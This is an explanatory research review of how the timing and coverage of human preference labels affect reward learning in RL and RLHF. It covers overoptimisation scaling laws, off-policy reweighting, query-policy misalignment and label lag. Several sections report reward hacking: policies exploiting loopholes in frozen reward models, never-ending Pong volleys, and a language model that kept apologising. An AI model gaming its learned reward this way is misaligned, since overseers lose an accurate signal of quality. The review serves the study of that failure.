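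The guarantee requires coverage, meaning that the labelled pairs must together differ in every feature direction that matters for choosing a policy. Proofs about fixed datasets often assume that the data already has good coverage. REGIME produces the coverage itself, but it assumes instead that the true reward is linear in features known in advance, and that the learned model of the environment is accurate, on average, under every policy the algorithm might consider.

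A single early batch can be enough under the first assumption, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, because labels on clumsy behaviour that covers all the features also determine the score of skilful behaviour. The reward networks in the Atari and robot experiments learn their own features from the labels, so nobody can list beforehand which differences the clips need to cover. PEBBLE's exploration is a rough substitute, but the proof does not apply to it, and PEBBLE still collects labels during training.

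Schlaginhaufen and colleagues analyse an approach between these two. Their algorithm explores by randomising its estimate of the reward and selects informative comparisons for each batch. They prove bounds for both the last policy and total regret.

### What the preparation costs

All of these methods need fewer labels because they use other resources. PEBBLE and REGIME need more experience of the environment, which is easy to collect in a simulator but can be dangerous to collect on a real robot. Ibarz and colleagues needed an expert, and Hejna and Sadigh needed comparisons from ten other tasks. The system in *UBP2* (2026) deliberately starts without earlier experience, a pre-trained reward model or a pre-trained model of the environment, which the paper calls a more realistic test of how efficiently a method uses feedback. A comparison that counts only labels will favour whichever method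 used the most other resources.

Demonstrations may take less extra effort than this suggests. Merker and colleagues compared their participants, who answered queries, with an earlier group who had taught a robot by moving its arm. The earlier group rated the physical demand at 31.7 on average, and the group answering queries rated it at 3.8. But overall workload was 24.2 for the earlier group and 17.4 for the query group, and with 12 people in each group this difference was not statistically significant.

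A project with a random policy can therefore make the early behaviour worth judging before it collects labels, if it has a simulator, an expert or data from related tasks. It then doesn't have to choose between labelling near-identical clips now and saving its labels for later. How much this helps depends on the task. Hejna and Sadigh point out that people can't give feedback on where a robot should move a block until the robot has learned to grasp it. If exploration never produces a grasp, and no demonstration or earlier task supplies one, the project has to wait to collect labels about moving the block.

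## Why do early labels lose value as the policy changes?

Even when early clips are worth judging and people judge them correctly, their labels lose value because the policy moves on to behaviour that they don't cover, and because training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. If the policy stopped changing, a label from the first hour would be as useful as one from the last.

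### How far the policy can fall short

Let true(π) be the average true reward that a policy π earns, and learned(π) the average score that the reward model gives it. Call the policy with the highest true reward "best" and the policy with the highest learned score "new". Then the new policy's shortfall in true reward is

true(best) − true(new) = [true(best) − learned(best)] + [learned(best) − learned(new)] + [learned(new) − true(new)]

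The learned scores on the right cancel, so this always holds. The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher learned score than the new one. Dropping it gives a bound:

true(best) − true(new) ≤ [true(best) − learned(best)] + [learned(new) − true(new)]

So the new policy's reward falls short of the best policy's by at most the reward model's underestimate of the best policy plus its overestimate of the new one. Suppose the best policy earns 10 and the reward model scores it 8, while the new policy earns 6 and the reward model scores it 9. The shortfall is 4, and the bound is 2 + 3 = 5. If training stops before reaching the highest possible learned score, the bound grows by at most the remaining gap in that score.

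Developers usually test a reward model on held-out labels, which come from the same early policy as the training labels. A good result shows that the model is accurate on that policy's behaviour. But neither bracket in the bound measures error on the early data, and both policies in the bound may behave quite differently from the early one.

New labels correct the reward model's overestimates more readily than its underestimates. The policy will do more of any behaviour the reward model overrates, so people will soon see it in the clips and can mark it down. But the policy will avoid behaviour the reward model underrates, so that behaviour may stay rare in the clips however many labels people give. Exploration and demonstrations help with underestimates because they show people behaviour that the learned reward would not have produced.

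### A small error in the wrong place

Imagine a robot that is learning to pick up a cup. The reward model overrates leaning on the table by 2 points and scores everything else exactly. The robot leans in 1% of the early data, so the average error on that data is only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. But training rewards leaning, and the policy ends up doing it half the time. The average error is now 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, although the reward model hasn't changed.

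In general, the average error can grow by at most a factor equal to the largest ratio between how often the new policy produces a behaviour and how often that behaviour appears in the early data. Here the ratio is 50. If the new policy produces a behaviour that never appeared in the early data, the ratio is infinite, and a test on that data puts no limit on the error under the new policy.

The same ratio makes fresh labels efficient. About 10 of the 1,000 clips in 500 early comparisons show the robot leaning. Once the policy leans half the time, we expect 10 such clips in only 10 new comparisons.

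The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this problem the reward-model generalization gap, the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and on the optimised policy's output. For language models, risky outputs include those with styles, lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the training comparisons.

Many more early labels would eventually correct the score for leaning. But Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even unlimited early labels may not be enough if the reward model can't match people's preferences everywhere. Fitting such a model produces the best compromise for the behaviour in the data, and a policy that behaves differently needs a different compromise. They illustrate this with a small task in which an action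 is a point on a plane and the true reward has many peaks and dips. Their reward model, a tiny network with four hidden units, ranked the initial policy's actions well but quickly became less accurate as the policy changed, and the policy's true reward rose and then fell.

Early labels can keep their value if the reward model can represent the true reward and the labels cover everything that matters. The linear case in the previous section meets both conditions, so a single early batch can be enough there.

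### Collecting every label at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested a version of their method that collected all its labels at the start of training. On the robot tasks, they gave each version 700 synthetic labels and averaged five runs. On Atari, they averaged three runs and used 5,500 synthetic labels, except for the early-label version, which got 5,000.

The version trained only on early labels performed poorly. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the policy encountering different situations as it changed, which left the reward model with only part of the true reward. Maximising that part sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots.

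A likely explanation is that a random Pong player misses most balls and rarely wins a point. From its clips, the reward model would learn a lot about missing but little about getting the ball past the opponent. A policy that returns every ball avoids what the labels marked as bad, so it can earn a high learned reward without winning points. In terms of the bound, the reward model underestimates a policy that wins points. When Christiano and colleagues spread the labels through training, a policy trained with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or nearly matched one trained on Pong's real score. The early-only version had more labels than that, so a lack of labels doesn't explain its failure.

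The synthetic labeller made no mistakes, so the failure also can't come from people struggling to judge clumsy play. But the experiment is extreme because all the early labels were for behaviour from a randomly initialised policy. It shows that collecting every label at that point is a bad plan for these tasks, but it doesn't show what share of the labels should come early.

In the standard Atari set-up, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 labels, so a run that collected 5,500 had discarded the oldest 2,500 by the end. They wanted new labels to have enough weight when the policy's behaviour had shifted.

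### Late labels from another policy

An experiment by Ibarz and colleagues suggests that lateness alone does not make labels better. For each of nine Atari games, they took the reward model from the most successful run with the full schedule of 6,800 synthetic labels, froze it, and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

The new policy didn't do significantly better than the original method in any game, even though its reward model was fully trained from the first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it exploited loopholes in the learned reward. In these games, its learned score rose sharply while its game score fell sharply.

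These reward models were trained on plenty of late behaviour, because most of their labels arrived during the original runs, including after the original policy had become skilled. They were also trained on early behaviour, because Ibarz and colleagues kept all the old labels. But every label came from the original policy's run, and a policy that starts again can take a different route and find loopholes that the original policy never used.

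During the original runs, the labeller could mark down a loophole as soon as it became common in the policy's behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the true score fall while the learned score rose in these runs too, especially when the labels contained errors, but the drops were temporary. They found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback. Labels therefore protect a policy when they cover its own behaviour. Late labels usually do, because they tend to come from the current policy, but a late label from another run may not.

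The frozen models had also looked reasonable when Ibarz and colleagues compared learned and true rewards on the behaviour of the policies trained alongside them. In most games the rewards matched fairly well, especially when summed over 1,000 steps. The match was looser over 25 steps. Ibarz and colleagues think policies exploited badly timed rewards in some games. For instance, if the reward comes slightly before the event that should earn it, a policy might collect it repeatedly without completing the event.

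Ibarz and colleagues didn't report a similar collapse in the other six games, so labels from one policy can sometimes be enough to train another. They also compared a full supply of new labels only with none, so we don't know how few would have closed the loopholes.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is training that keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case where a language model's reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy learned to keep apologising, and training collapsed.

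The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models from the GPT-3 series. They used a large reward model as a synthetic labeller and treated its scores as the truth. They then fitted smaller reward models to its choices and optimised policies against the smaller models.

They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the initial policy. This is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

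- For best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score, the gain is d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, the gain is d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. A larger α makes the initial gain faster, and a larger β makes overoptimisation start sooner. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 in best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 responses. At d = 4 the gain is back to zero, even though the learned scores of the chosen responses have kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

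They attribute the eventual decline mainly to the policy producing outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. They calculate that repeated rounds of fresh labels should reduce this part of the loss, but not the part caused by ordinary noise in the reward model.

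More labels also helped even when they came from the same source. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models barely did better than chance. Above that, more comparisons led to higher true reward and less overoptimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not help.

A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from the initial policy. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early. It could keep the policy close enough to the initial one for the old labels to still apply, but it didn't improve the true reward at a given distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

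Some later methods train the policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of true reward.

#### How far a fixed set of labels can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, approach the question with a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve. They prove that

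gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p is the probability that a given response is relevant to a given prompt.

The part with K limits how much any policy can gain by moving a given distance. The part with M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to the prompt. In this model the labels give no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response among those compared. The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so the gain grows very slowly with the number of labels.

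The logarithm is about 7.6 when pM is 1,000 and about 14.5 when pM is a million. A thousand times as many labels therefore support less than twice the KL divergence and raise the limit on the gain by only 38%. Moving the policy beyond the KL divergence that the labels support can't increase the gain and risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction using 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. These results are therefore stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. With the two larger reward models and error-free labels, the √(log M) curve fit significantly better than the log M curve.

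These limits apply to labels on pairs chosen in advance, without any information about their rewards. When people label the current policy's behaviour, the pairs depend on earlier labels, which the proof doesn't cover. Real reward models can also generalise from one response to another, which the simplified model mostly rules out. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from the initial model without training a policy. The results are a reason not to keep adding labels on the initial policy's responses, but they don't show how much better it would be to label the current policy's responses. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection, human labels and policy training to future work.

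### Correcting the reward model without new labels

If the old labels describe the wrong mix of behaviour, one remedy is to change the mix. Ackermann and colleagues use importance weighting, which counts some labelled pairs more than others when refitting the reward model. For a pair of responses A and B, the weight is

weight = [new(A) / old(A)] × [new(B) / old(B)]

where new(A) is the probability that the current policy writes A, and old(A) is the probability that the policy behind the labels would have written it. If the current policy is three times as likely to write A and twice as likely to write B, the pair counts six times. With unlimited old labels, the reweighted reward model would fit the current policy's behaviour as well as that type of model can. This requires that the old policy had at least some chance of producing everything the current one does, which holds for standard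 language models.

With few labels, the correction can fail where the policy has changed most. The robot's leaning rose from 1% to 50% of clips, so a pair in which both clips show leaning should get a weight of 50 × 50 = 2,500. But only one early pair in 10,000 is like this, so a set of 500 labels will probably contain none. About 10 of the 500 pairs will have one leaning clip, and each will get a weight of about 25. Those 10 pairs would make up about two-thirds of the total weight, so a few mistaken answers among them could badly distort the reward model.

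Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight. The error typically falls with the square root of the number of labels, so offsetting a tenfold increase in that weight takes a hundred times as many labels.

In their language-model experiments, they raised each weight to the power 0.001 and limited it further with a second adjustment. The first step alone reduces a weight of 2,500 to about 1.008. This makes the fit more stable but removes most of the correction, except for responses whose probabilities have changed by enormous factors.

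The full method, which alternated between training the policy and refitting the reward model to the old labels, still improved results. A separate reward model provided the labels and judged the final outputs. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, the policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard training, averaged over three runs. The gains were smaller on a chatbot task.

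Much of the improvement may have come from a change to the KL penalty, which normally keeps the policy close to its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues moved this reference point to the latest policy each time they refitted the reward model. In a comparison on the summarisation task, with one run of each version, standard training won 59.6% of the time. Moving the reference point without refitting the reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. That leaves roughly 4 percentage points for the reweighted reward model.

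Other recent methods adapt the reward model to the current policy more directly. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) keeps adjusting a reward model trained on old preferences to the current policy's responses, and reports faster training and better results on a separate test. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* adapts the reward model to the policy's hidden states, the internal activity of its network, so that the policy can't keep exploiting one fixed pattern.

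Corrections like these can keep a set of labels useful for longer, but they can't replace fresh ones. Reweighting changes how much each old label counts but adds no labels for behaviour that nobody has compared. If the policy finds a loophole missing from the old data, the loophole's score is still an extrapolation, however the old labels are weighted. Ackermann and colleagues propose their method because new comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, but none of the methods in their main comparison received fresh labels, so their results don't show how many new labels the correction would save. The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* still lists off-policy preference data as a major bottleneck and leaves turning it into usable on-policy labels to future research.

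## What changes when the policy or the labels lag behind?

Labels collected throughout training can still describe outdated behaviour. Suppose a robot's reward model changes at step 100,000. The policy needs thousands of steps to learn to score well under the changed model, a delay called agent lag. The software then sends people clips from step 110,000, but training continues while they watch, and their labels reach the reward model only at step 150,000, a label lag of 40,000 steps. The software might also pick clips at random from the robot's whole history. Some would show behaviour from step 5,000, and their labels would be out of date even if people answered instantly.

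Papers on reward learning have no agreed names for these delays. Christiano and colleagues describe a shift in distribution, while Lee and colleagues describe a "non-stationary" reward, meaning one that changes during training. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* is named for the problem of asking about behaviour that the current policy rarely produces. The delays call for different responses, since agent lag is a reason to wait before asking and label lag is a reason to get answers back sooner. Drawing clips from old experience is a design choice that developers can change.

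### Letting the policy act on its scores

A reward model's mistakes show up in the clips only after the policy has started to act on them. When the reward model first starts to overrate leaning on the table, the robot from the previous section still rarely leans. Most labels collected at that point would be for behaviour that people had already judged in the previous round.

*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* describes a longer wait between feedback sessions, partly for this reason. On two robot-arm tasks, closing a window and closing a door, the synthetic labeller answered queries every 5,000 steps and a person every 10,000. The researchers made the change after noticing that people labelled inconsistently. They also let people skip queries, chose more queries at random, and cut the label budget for the window task from 200 to 64, so their results don't show whether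 the longer interval helped.

Waiting for new labels also gives the policy more time to exploit a mistake in the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the reward model was frozen and received no more labels. When labels kept arriving, falls in the true score were temporary. A temporary fall does little harm if only the final policy matters and the policy can recover, but it does more if people are already using the system while it learns.

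The best interval is therefore probably close to the time the policy takes to change its behaviour after a reward update. Developers can roughly estimate this time from the learned score, which should rise as the policy adapts. Waiting until the score stops rising would be risky, since an overoptimising policy can keep raising it for a long time.

### How late human answers arrive

Ibarz and colleagues divided each Atari run of 50 million steps into 500 blocks of 100,000 steps and kept the reward model fixed within a block. The synthetic labeller provided labels immediately after each block, while people labelled clips about every six hours, or about every 12 blocks (1.2 million steps). Each run therefore had roughly 40 rounds of human labelling, compared with 500 rounds when the labels were synthetic.

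If the clips come evenly from the whole interval, a synthetic label describes behaviour that is 50,000 steps old on average when the label arrives, and a human label describes behaviour at least 600,000 steps old.

The delay matters most near the start, when the schedule asks for the most labels and the policy is probably changing fastest. After the initial 500 labels, Ibarz and colleagues spread the other 6,300 over the run at a rate roughly proportional to

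5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

where T is the number of steps so far. By this formula, about 560 labels fall due in the first 1.2 million steps. The synthetic labeller would deliver them in 12 instalments, and the reward model could improve after each one. People would deliver them all at the end, so the policy would train for 1.2 million steps on a reward model fitted to the initial 500 labels. Around step 40 million, an interval of the same length brings only about 70 labels.

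This difference in timing confounds their comparison of human and synthetic feedback. Human labels gave clearly worse results than synthetic labels in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, better results in Beam Rider, and similar results in most of the other games. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the worse results to the content of the labels. In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game score doesn't do, so the policy became passive. People also got 5% to 10% of their labels wrong. When the synthetic labeller made mistakes at those rates, performance fell significantly in Montezuma's Revenge but changed little in most games.

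Ibarz and colleagues did not run the equivalent test for delay, in which a synthetic labeller would answer only every 1.2 million steps. Their explanation is plausible because it fits what the labellers preferred, but delay may have contributed. The similar results in most other games suggest that label lag of this size often does little harm. That evidence is weak, however, because the team had only one human-labelled run per game, and a benefit from what people preferred could have hidden harm from delay.

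Christiano and colleagues had a related problem with contractors who worked at uneven rates. On most Atari games, human labels worked as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers suggest that this may be due to labelling errors, disagreements between contractors, and bursts of labelling that concentrated the labels on a narrow part of the policy's behaviour. They attribute irregular progress on the simulated hopping robot to one contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule.

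Label lag depends on how much training happens before an answer arrives, so developers can remove it by pausing the policy until then. The algorithm in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* gets its answers before the policy takes another step. To keep the labeller busy, the researchers had one person train four policies in parallel. Answering all the queries took about 45 minutes for the window task and an hour for the door task, including the training in between. Pausing is harder to justify when training takes days and the labellers work in shifts, because expensive hardware sits idle while waiting for answers.

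### Asking about behaviour the policy has abandoned

Software that draws queries from a store of past experience often picks the pairs the reward model is most uncertain about, since answers to those should improve the reward model the most. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* argues that such answers may still do little to improve the policy.

For example, suppose that 80% of a robot's stored experience shows crawling and 20% shows walking, and that the reward model's score for each is off by 1 point. A label that corrects the score for crawling would reduce the average error over the stored experience by 0.8 points, compared with 0.2 for walking, so a rule that selects labels to improve the reward model as a whole would select crawling. But the robot now only walks, so only the label for walking would remove the error on its current behaviour.

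The researchers demonstrated the problem on a task where a point has to move across a flat space to a goal. They allowed eight labels, one per session, on clips of five steps. When the software chose clips at random or by the reward model's uncertainty, most came from places that the current policy rarely visited. When it chose recent clips, the policy learned faster. The learned reward discouraged detours more strongly than the true reward, which was the negative distance to the goal.

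They also give an error bound to explain why recent clips help. Algorithms like PEBBLE train a value function, which predicts the total future reward from taking an action in a situation, and they train the policy to choose actions with high predicted values. For the current policy, the average error in these predictions satisfies

error ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the reward model's average error per step on the policy's own behaviour, and α is the error that would remain in the value function if the learned reward were correct. The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step into the future. With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 per step can cause an error of up to 1 in the predicted total. The bound doesn't include errors about behaviour the policy never produces.

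The bound covers only how accurately the algorithm evaluates the current policy. To improve the policy, the algorithm also has to evaluate actions the policy rarely takes, and labels on recent behaviour give little information about those.

#### The two remedies

The researchers combined two changes in a method called QPA:

- **Recent queries.** The software picks pairs at random from the latest episodes only, usually the latest 10. It needs only one reward model, because it no longer compares several to find uncertain pairs.
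- **Recent experience in training.** Half of the experience used to train the value function comes from those same episodes, and half comes from the full store. The value function therefore gets more practice on behaviour that the reward model scores accurately. Once the labels run out, the algorithm goes back to sampling evenly from the full store.

The settings listed for PEBBLE include a query store of 100 episodes. Episodes in the walking and running tasks last 1,000 steps, so PEBBLE's queries could reach back 100,000 steps. On the walker and cheetah tasks, feedback sessions came every 20,000 steps, so a clip could come from a policy trained on a reward model five versions old. QPA's clips came from the latest 10,000 steps, after the policy had spent 10,000 steps adapting to the latest reward model. QPA's small store therefore also reduces agent lag.

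The table below gives the results with synthetic labels, averaged over five runs. The first six rows show true reward per episode, and the last three show the percentage of successful attempts. SURF is a version of PEBBLE that creates extra labels from the reward model's confident predictions. The last column shows results for the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
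|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, running | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
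| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the highest average of the three preference-based methods on every task. But results varied a lot between runs, and QPA's lead over PEBBLE was larger than both methods' standard deviations only on the two walker tasks. On the door and drawer tasks, the leads were 5 to 7 percentage points, while the standard deviations were mostly around 40 points.

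QPA saved the most labels on the walker's walking task, where it averaged 672 with 60 labels, while PEBBLE averaged 571 with 150. But recent queries don't make a very small budget sufficient. With 5,000 labels on the humanoid task, QPA scored 79 and PEBBLE 28, while training on the true reward gave 503.

#### What the gains depend on

QPA also cuts each labelled pair of clips into 20 pairs of shorter ones to give the reward model more training examples, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of recent queries. In a separate test, the researchers added only recent queries to PEBBLE. On the walker and cheetah tasks, the clips became much more typical of the current policy and performance improved considerably. They also added the components to PEBBLE one after another. Recent queries and recent experience worked best together, and cutting up the clips usually helped, but not always.

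The store can also be too small. When it holds only a few episodes, the clips tend to look alike, which makes the comparisons less informative. The researchers tried stores of 5, 10 and 50 episodes and recommend 10 for most tasks. On the quadruped running task, 50 episodes brought no improvement. With sessions every 30,000 steps, a store of that size includes episodes from before the previous reward update.

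The QPA paper also tested whether mixing in older clips would help the reward model learn about better behaviour elsewhere. Drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the full store of clips made performance worse on the walking and running tasks. The paper attributes this to random old clips showing high-reward behaviour only by chance. The result is evidence against using old clips for this purpose, but not against using demonstrations, which show good behaviour deliberately. QPA still depends on exploration, which comes from the learning algorithm's bonus for varying its actions. Removing this bonus hurt performance.

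A reward model that is accurate only near the current policy needs new labels as the policy changes. On the quadruped tasks, QPA at first learned faster than an agent trained on the true reward, but it stopped improving after the labels ended. With more labels, spread over the whole run, it often learned faster than that agent, and on the running task it also reached a higher score. A project that relies on recent queries should therefore save some of its labels for later in training.

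Most of these experiments used a synthetic labeller, but the researchers also labelled 100 pairs of clips themselves for the cheetah task. With these human labels, QPA again did notably better than PEBBLE.

The evidence is weaker for robot arms. *SENIOR*, which proposes a competing method, compared QPA and PEBBLE on six arm tasks with a synthetic labeller, and both averaged a 53% success rate after a million steps. QPA did much better at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) but worse at closing a window (26% against 60%). It also did worse at unlocking a door (28% against 52%), where it had been slightly ahead in the original experiments. One possible explanation is that researchers have less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own, although *SENIOR* used the settings from the original papers. Another is that an arm may go many episodes without touching the object it is supposed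 to move, in which case its recent clips show little worth judging. The original QPA experiments used larger stores of 30 or 60 episodes for arm tasks.

### Keeping old experience and old labels usable

Stored experience can also mislead the policy because each record keeps the score that the reward model gave it at the time. Suppose an old reward model gave leaning 2 points and the latest one gives it none. If 80% of the stored records of leaning carry the old score, the policy learns from an average score of 1.6 points and keeps leaning, even though people have already corrected the mistake.

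PEBBLE corrects outdated rewards in stored experience by rescoring it with the current reward model, which is called relabelling. This replaces only the reward model's scores, not the preference labels, so it needs no new human answers. Lee and colleagues credit relabelling with making old experience reusable, which greatly reduced the experience and feedback PEBBLE needed. Ibarz and colleagues got the same effect by calculating scores each time the algorithm drew a batch of records for training, instead of storing them.

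Relabelling shortens agent lag but can't eliminate it, because the value function has learned from the old scores and needs further training before its predictions reflect the new ones. Christiano and colleagues avoided stale scores by using on-policy algorithms, which don't reuse old experience. This also meant that their clips came from recent behaviour, so query-policy misalignment hardly arose. But on-policy algorithms need far more experience than off-policy ones to learn the same task.

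Old preference labels need a different remedy, because only people can replace them. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues limited the reward model's training set to the latest 3,000 labels, so the newest 100 made up 3.3% of it, compared with 1.8% if all 5,500 had been kept. The limit also shortened each pass through the labels. The reward model trained continuously alongside the policy and processed about one label for every 10 policy steps, so a pass took about 30,000 steps instead of 55,000.

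By the end of a run, the reward model was no longer trained on any of the 500 labels on the random policy. Those labels had already served their purpose, but discarding them was risky. If the policy later returned to an old mistake, there might be no labels left that marked it as bad. New clips would eventually show the mistake, and people would have to judge it again. Ibarz and colleagues kept all of their labels. Neither team compared the two approaches, so it isn't clear whether 3,000 labels was a good limit.

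### Asynchronous training of language models

In work on language models, asynchronous RLHF usually means generating responses and training the policy at the same time. Some processors generate responses with a copy of the policy, while others train the policy on responses generated earlier. Neither group waits for the other, which saves time, but the policy learns from the output of a slightly older version of itself. Late human answers aren't the issue here, because a reward model scores the responses.

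Training can tolerate more of this staleness when each update moves the policy less. Suppose each update raises a response's log probability by 0.01. The policy is then about 1.1 times as likely to write that response after 10 updates as it was originally, and about 2.7 times as likely after 100. If each update raises the log probability by only 0.001, the ratio is still about 1.1 after 100 updates. A rule that discards responses more than 10 updates old could therefore be sensible for one system but throw away usable responses in another. The Atari and robot experiments don't supply a limit either, because a language model's update doesn't correspond to a fixed number of game steps.

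The reward model can also be out of date, even if the latest policy wrote every response. It might have learned from labels on responses from a version of the policy that developers replaced months ago. The current policy could still overoptimise it, and shortening the delay between writing responses and training on them would not prevent that.

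## How does the state of the reward model change the value of the next label?

A label changes the reward model little if the model already predicted it. Suppose the model gives a probability p that a person prefers clip A to clip B. Training on an answer of A raises the score difference r(A) − r(B), and training on an answer of B lowers it. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to this difference has size 1 − p for an answer of A and p for an answer of B. If p is 0.95, those sizes are 0.05 and 0.95.

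If people choose A with probability q, the average push towards A is

q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

Over many labels, the scores therefore move steadily only where the model's predictions are wrong. Elsewhere the pushes cancel out.

### Four states and their signs

A reward model can be untrained, overfitted to a few labels, accurate on the policy's current behaviour, or accurate only on its old behaviour. Developers can tell these states apart by measuring how often the model predicts the preferred clip in three sets of labels. One set is fresh labels, which people have just given on the current policy's behaviour. If developers test the model on these labels before training on them, they don't need to collect extra labels for the test.

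| State | Training labels | Held-out old labels | Fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none yet | about 50% | about 50% |
| Overfitted to few labels | high | much lower | much lower |
| Accurate on current behaviour | high | high | high |
| Accurate on old behaviour only | high | high | low |

An untrained model gives small random scores, so most of its predictions are close to 50% and nearly every label has a strength of about 0.5. At this point, labels on any pair of clearly different clips are useful. It can be hard to tell from a small sample when the model has moved to the next state. With 50 pairs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 7 percentage points, so a result of 60% is only weak evidence that the model has learned anything.

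After a few labels, the reward model can predict all of them using irrelevant features, such as the brightness of the floor. If there are 1,000 such features, each equally likely to be higher in either clip, we expect about 31 to have been higher in the preferred clip every time after 5 labels, and about one after 10. Each new label halves the number of features that still fit, on average, provided it comes from a new situation and not from a near-copy of an earlier clip.

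A much higher loss on held-out labels than on training labels is a sign of overfitting. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They held out about 37% of the labels for each of their reward models. Ibarz and colleagues held out the same share but had only one reward model, so about 184 of their first 500 labels did not directly train it.

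A high loss alone is harder to interpret. Each tie has a loss of at least 0.69 however good the model is, so the minimum loss is high in games with many ties. Ibarz and colleagues found that the reward model's loss in the racing game Enduro was more than four times the minimum, yet the policy played well. The model had missed small differences in speed but had learned that crashes were bad.

When the reward model is accurate on current behaviour, most new labels match its predictions. They still help detect when the model becomes inaccurate. They can also correct the sizes of rewards, which accuracy on pairs doesn't measure. A person who compares rewards of 10 and 11 gives the same label as one who compares 10 and 100, so the model needs comparisons with rewards in between to learn the difference. Ibarz and colleagues found this problem in Seaquest, where preferences didn't capture how much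 larger the reward is for rescuing all the divers than for shooting enemies.

A new label is most valuable when the reward model is confidently wrong about the current policy's behavior. If the model gives the worse clip a 95% chance of being preferred, a correct label produces a loss gradient of 0.95 with respect to the difference in predicted reward. That is almost twice the 0.5 it would have produced before training, when the model gave each clip about 50%. This problem shows up as a fall in accuracy on new labels while accuracy on old held-out labels stays high.

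However, fresh pairs may simply be harder, because a policy's clips may become more alike as it improves. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even a perfect reward model predicts people's choices about 95% of the time when the clips differ by 3 points, but only 73% of the time when they differ by 1. Developers should therefore compare the model's accuracy with the accuracy its own probabilities imply. A model that gets 73% right when its probabilities imply 73% is working as well as it can, but one that gets 60% right when they imply 95% needs new labels. The fresh pairs for this test should be a random sample, since a rule that picks difficult pairs would make any model look worse.

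### What an ensemble measures

An ensemble is a group of reward models that learn the same task separately. Christiano and colleagues used three and trained each on its own sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so a sample could repeat some labels and omit others. To choose queries, the software generated ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it needed, had each model predict the preferred clip, and kept the pairs with the highest variance between predictions.

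If the three models predict 10%, 50% and 90% for a pair, a label will show which of them is closest to right. If all three predict 50%, the pair is a toss-up under every model, and the variance of their predictions is zero. A single model can't distinguish these cases, so the entropy rule, which picks the pairs where one model's prediction is closest to 50%, would favour both.

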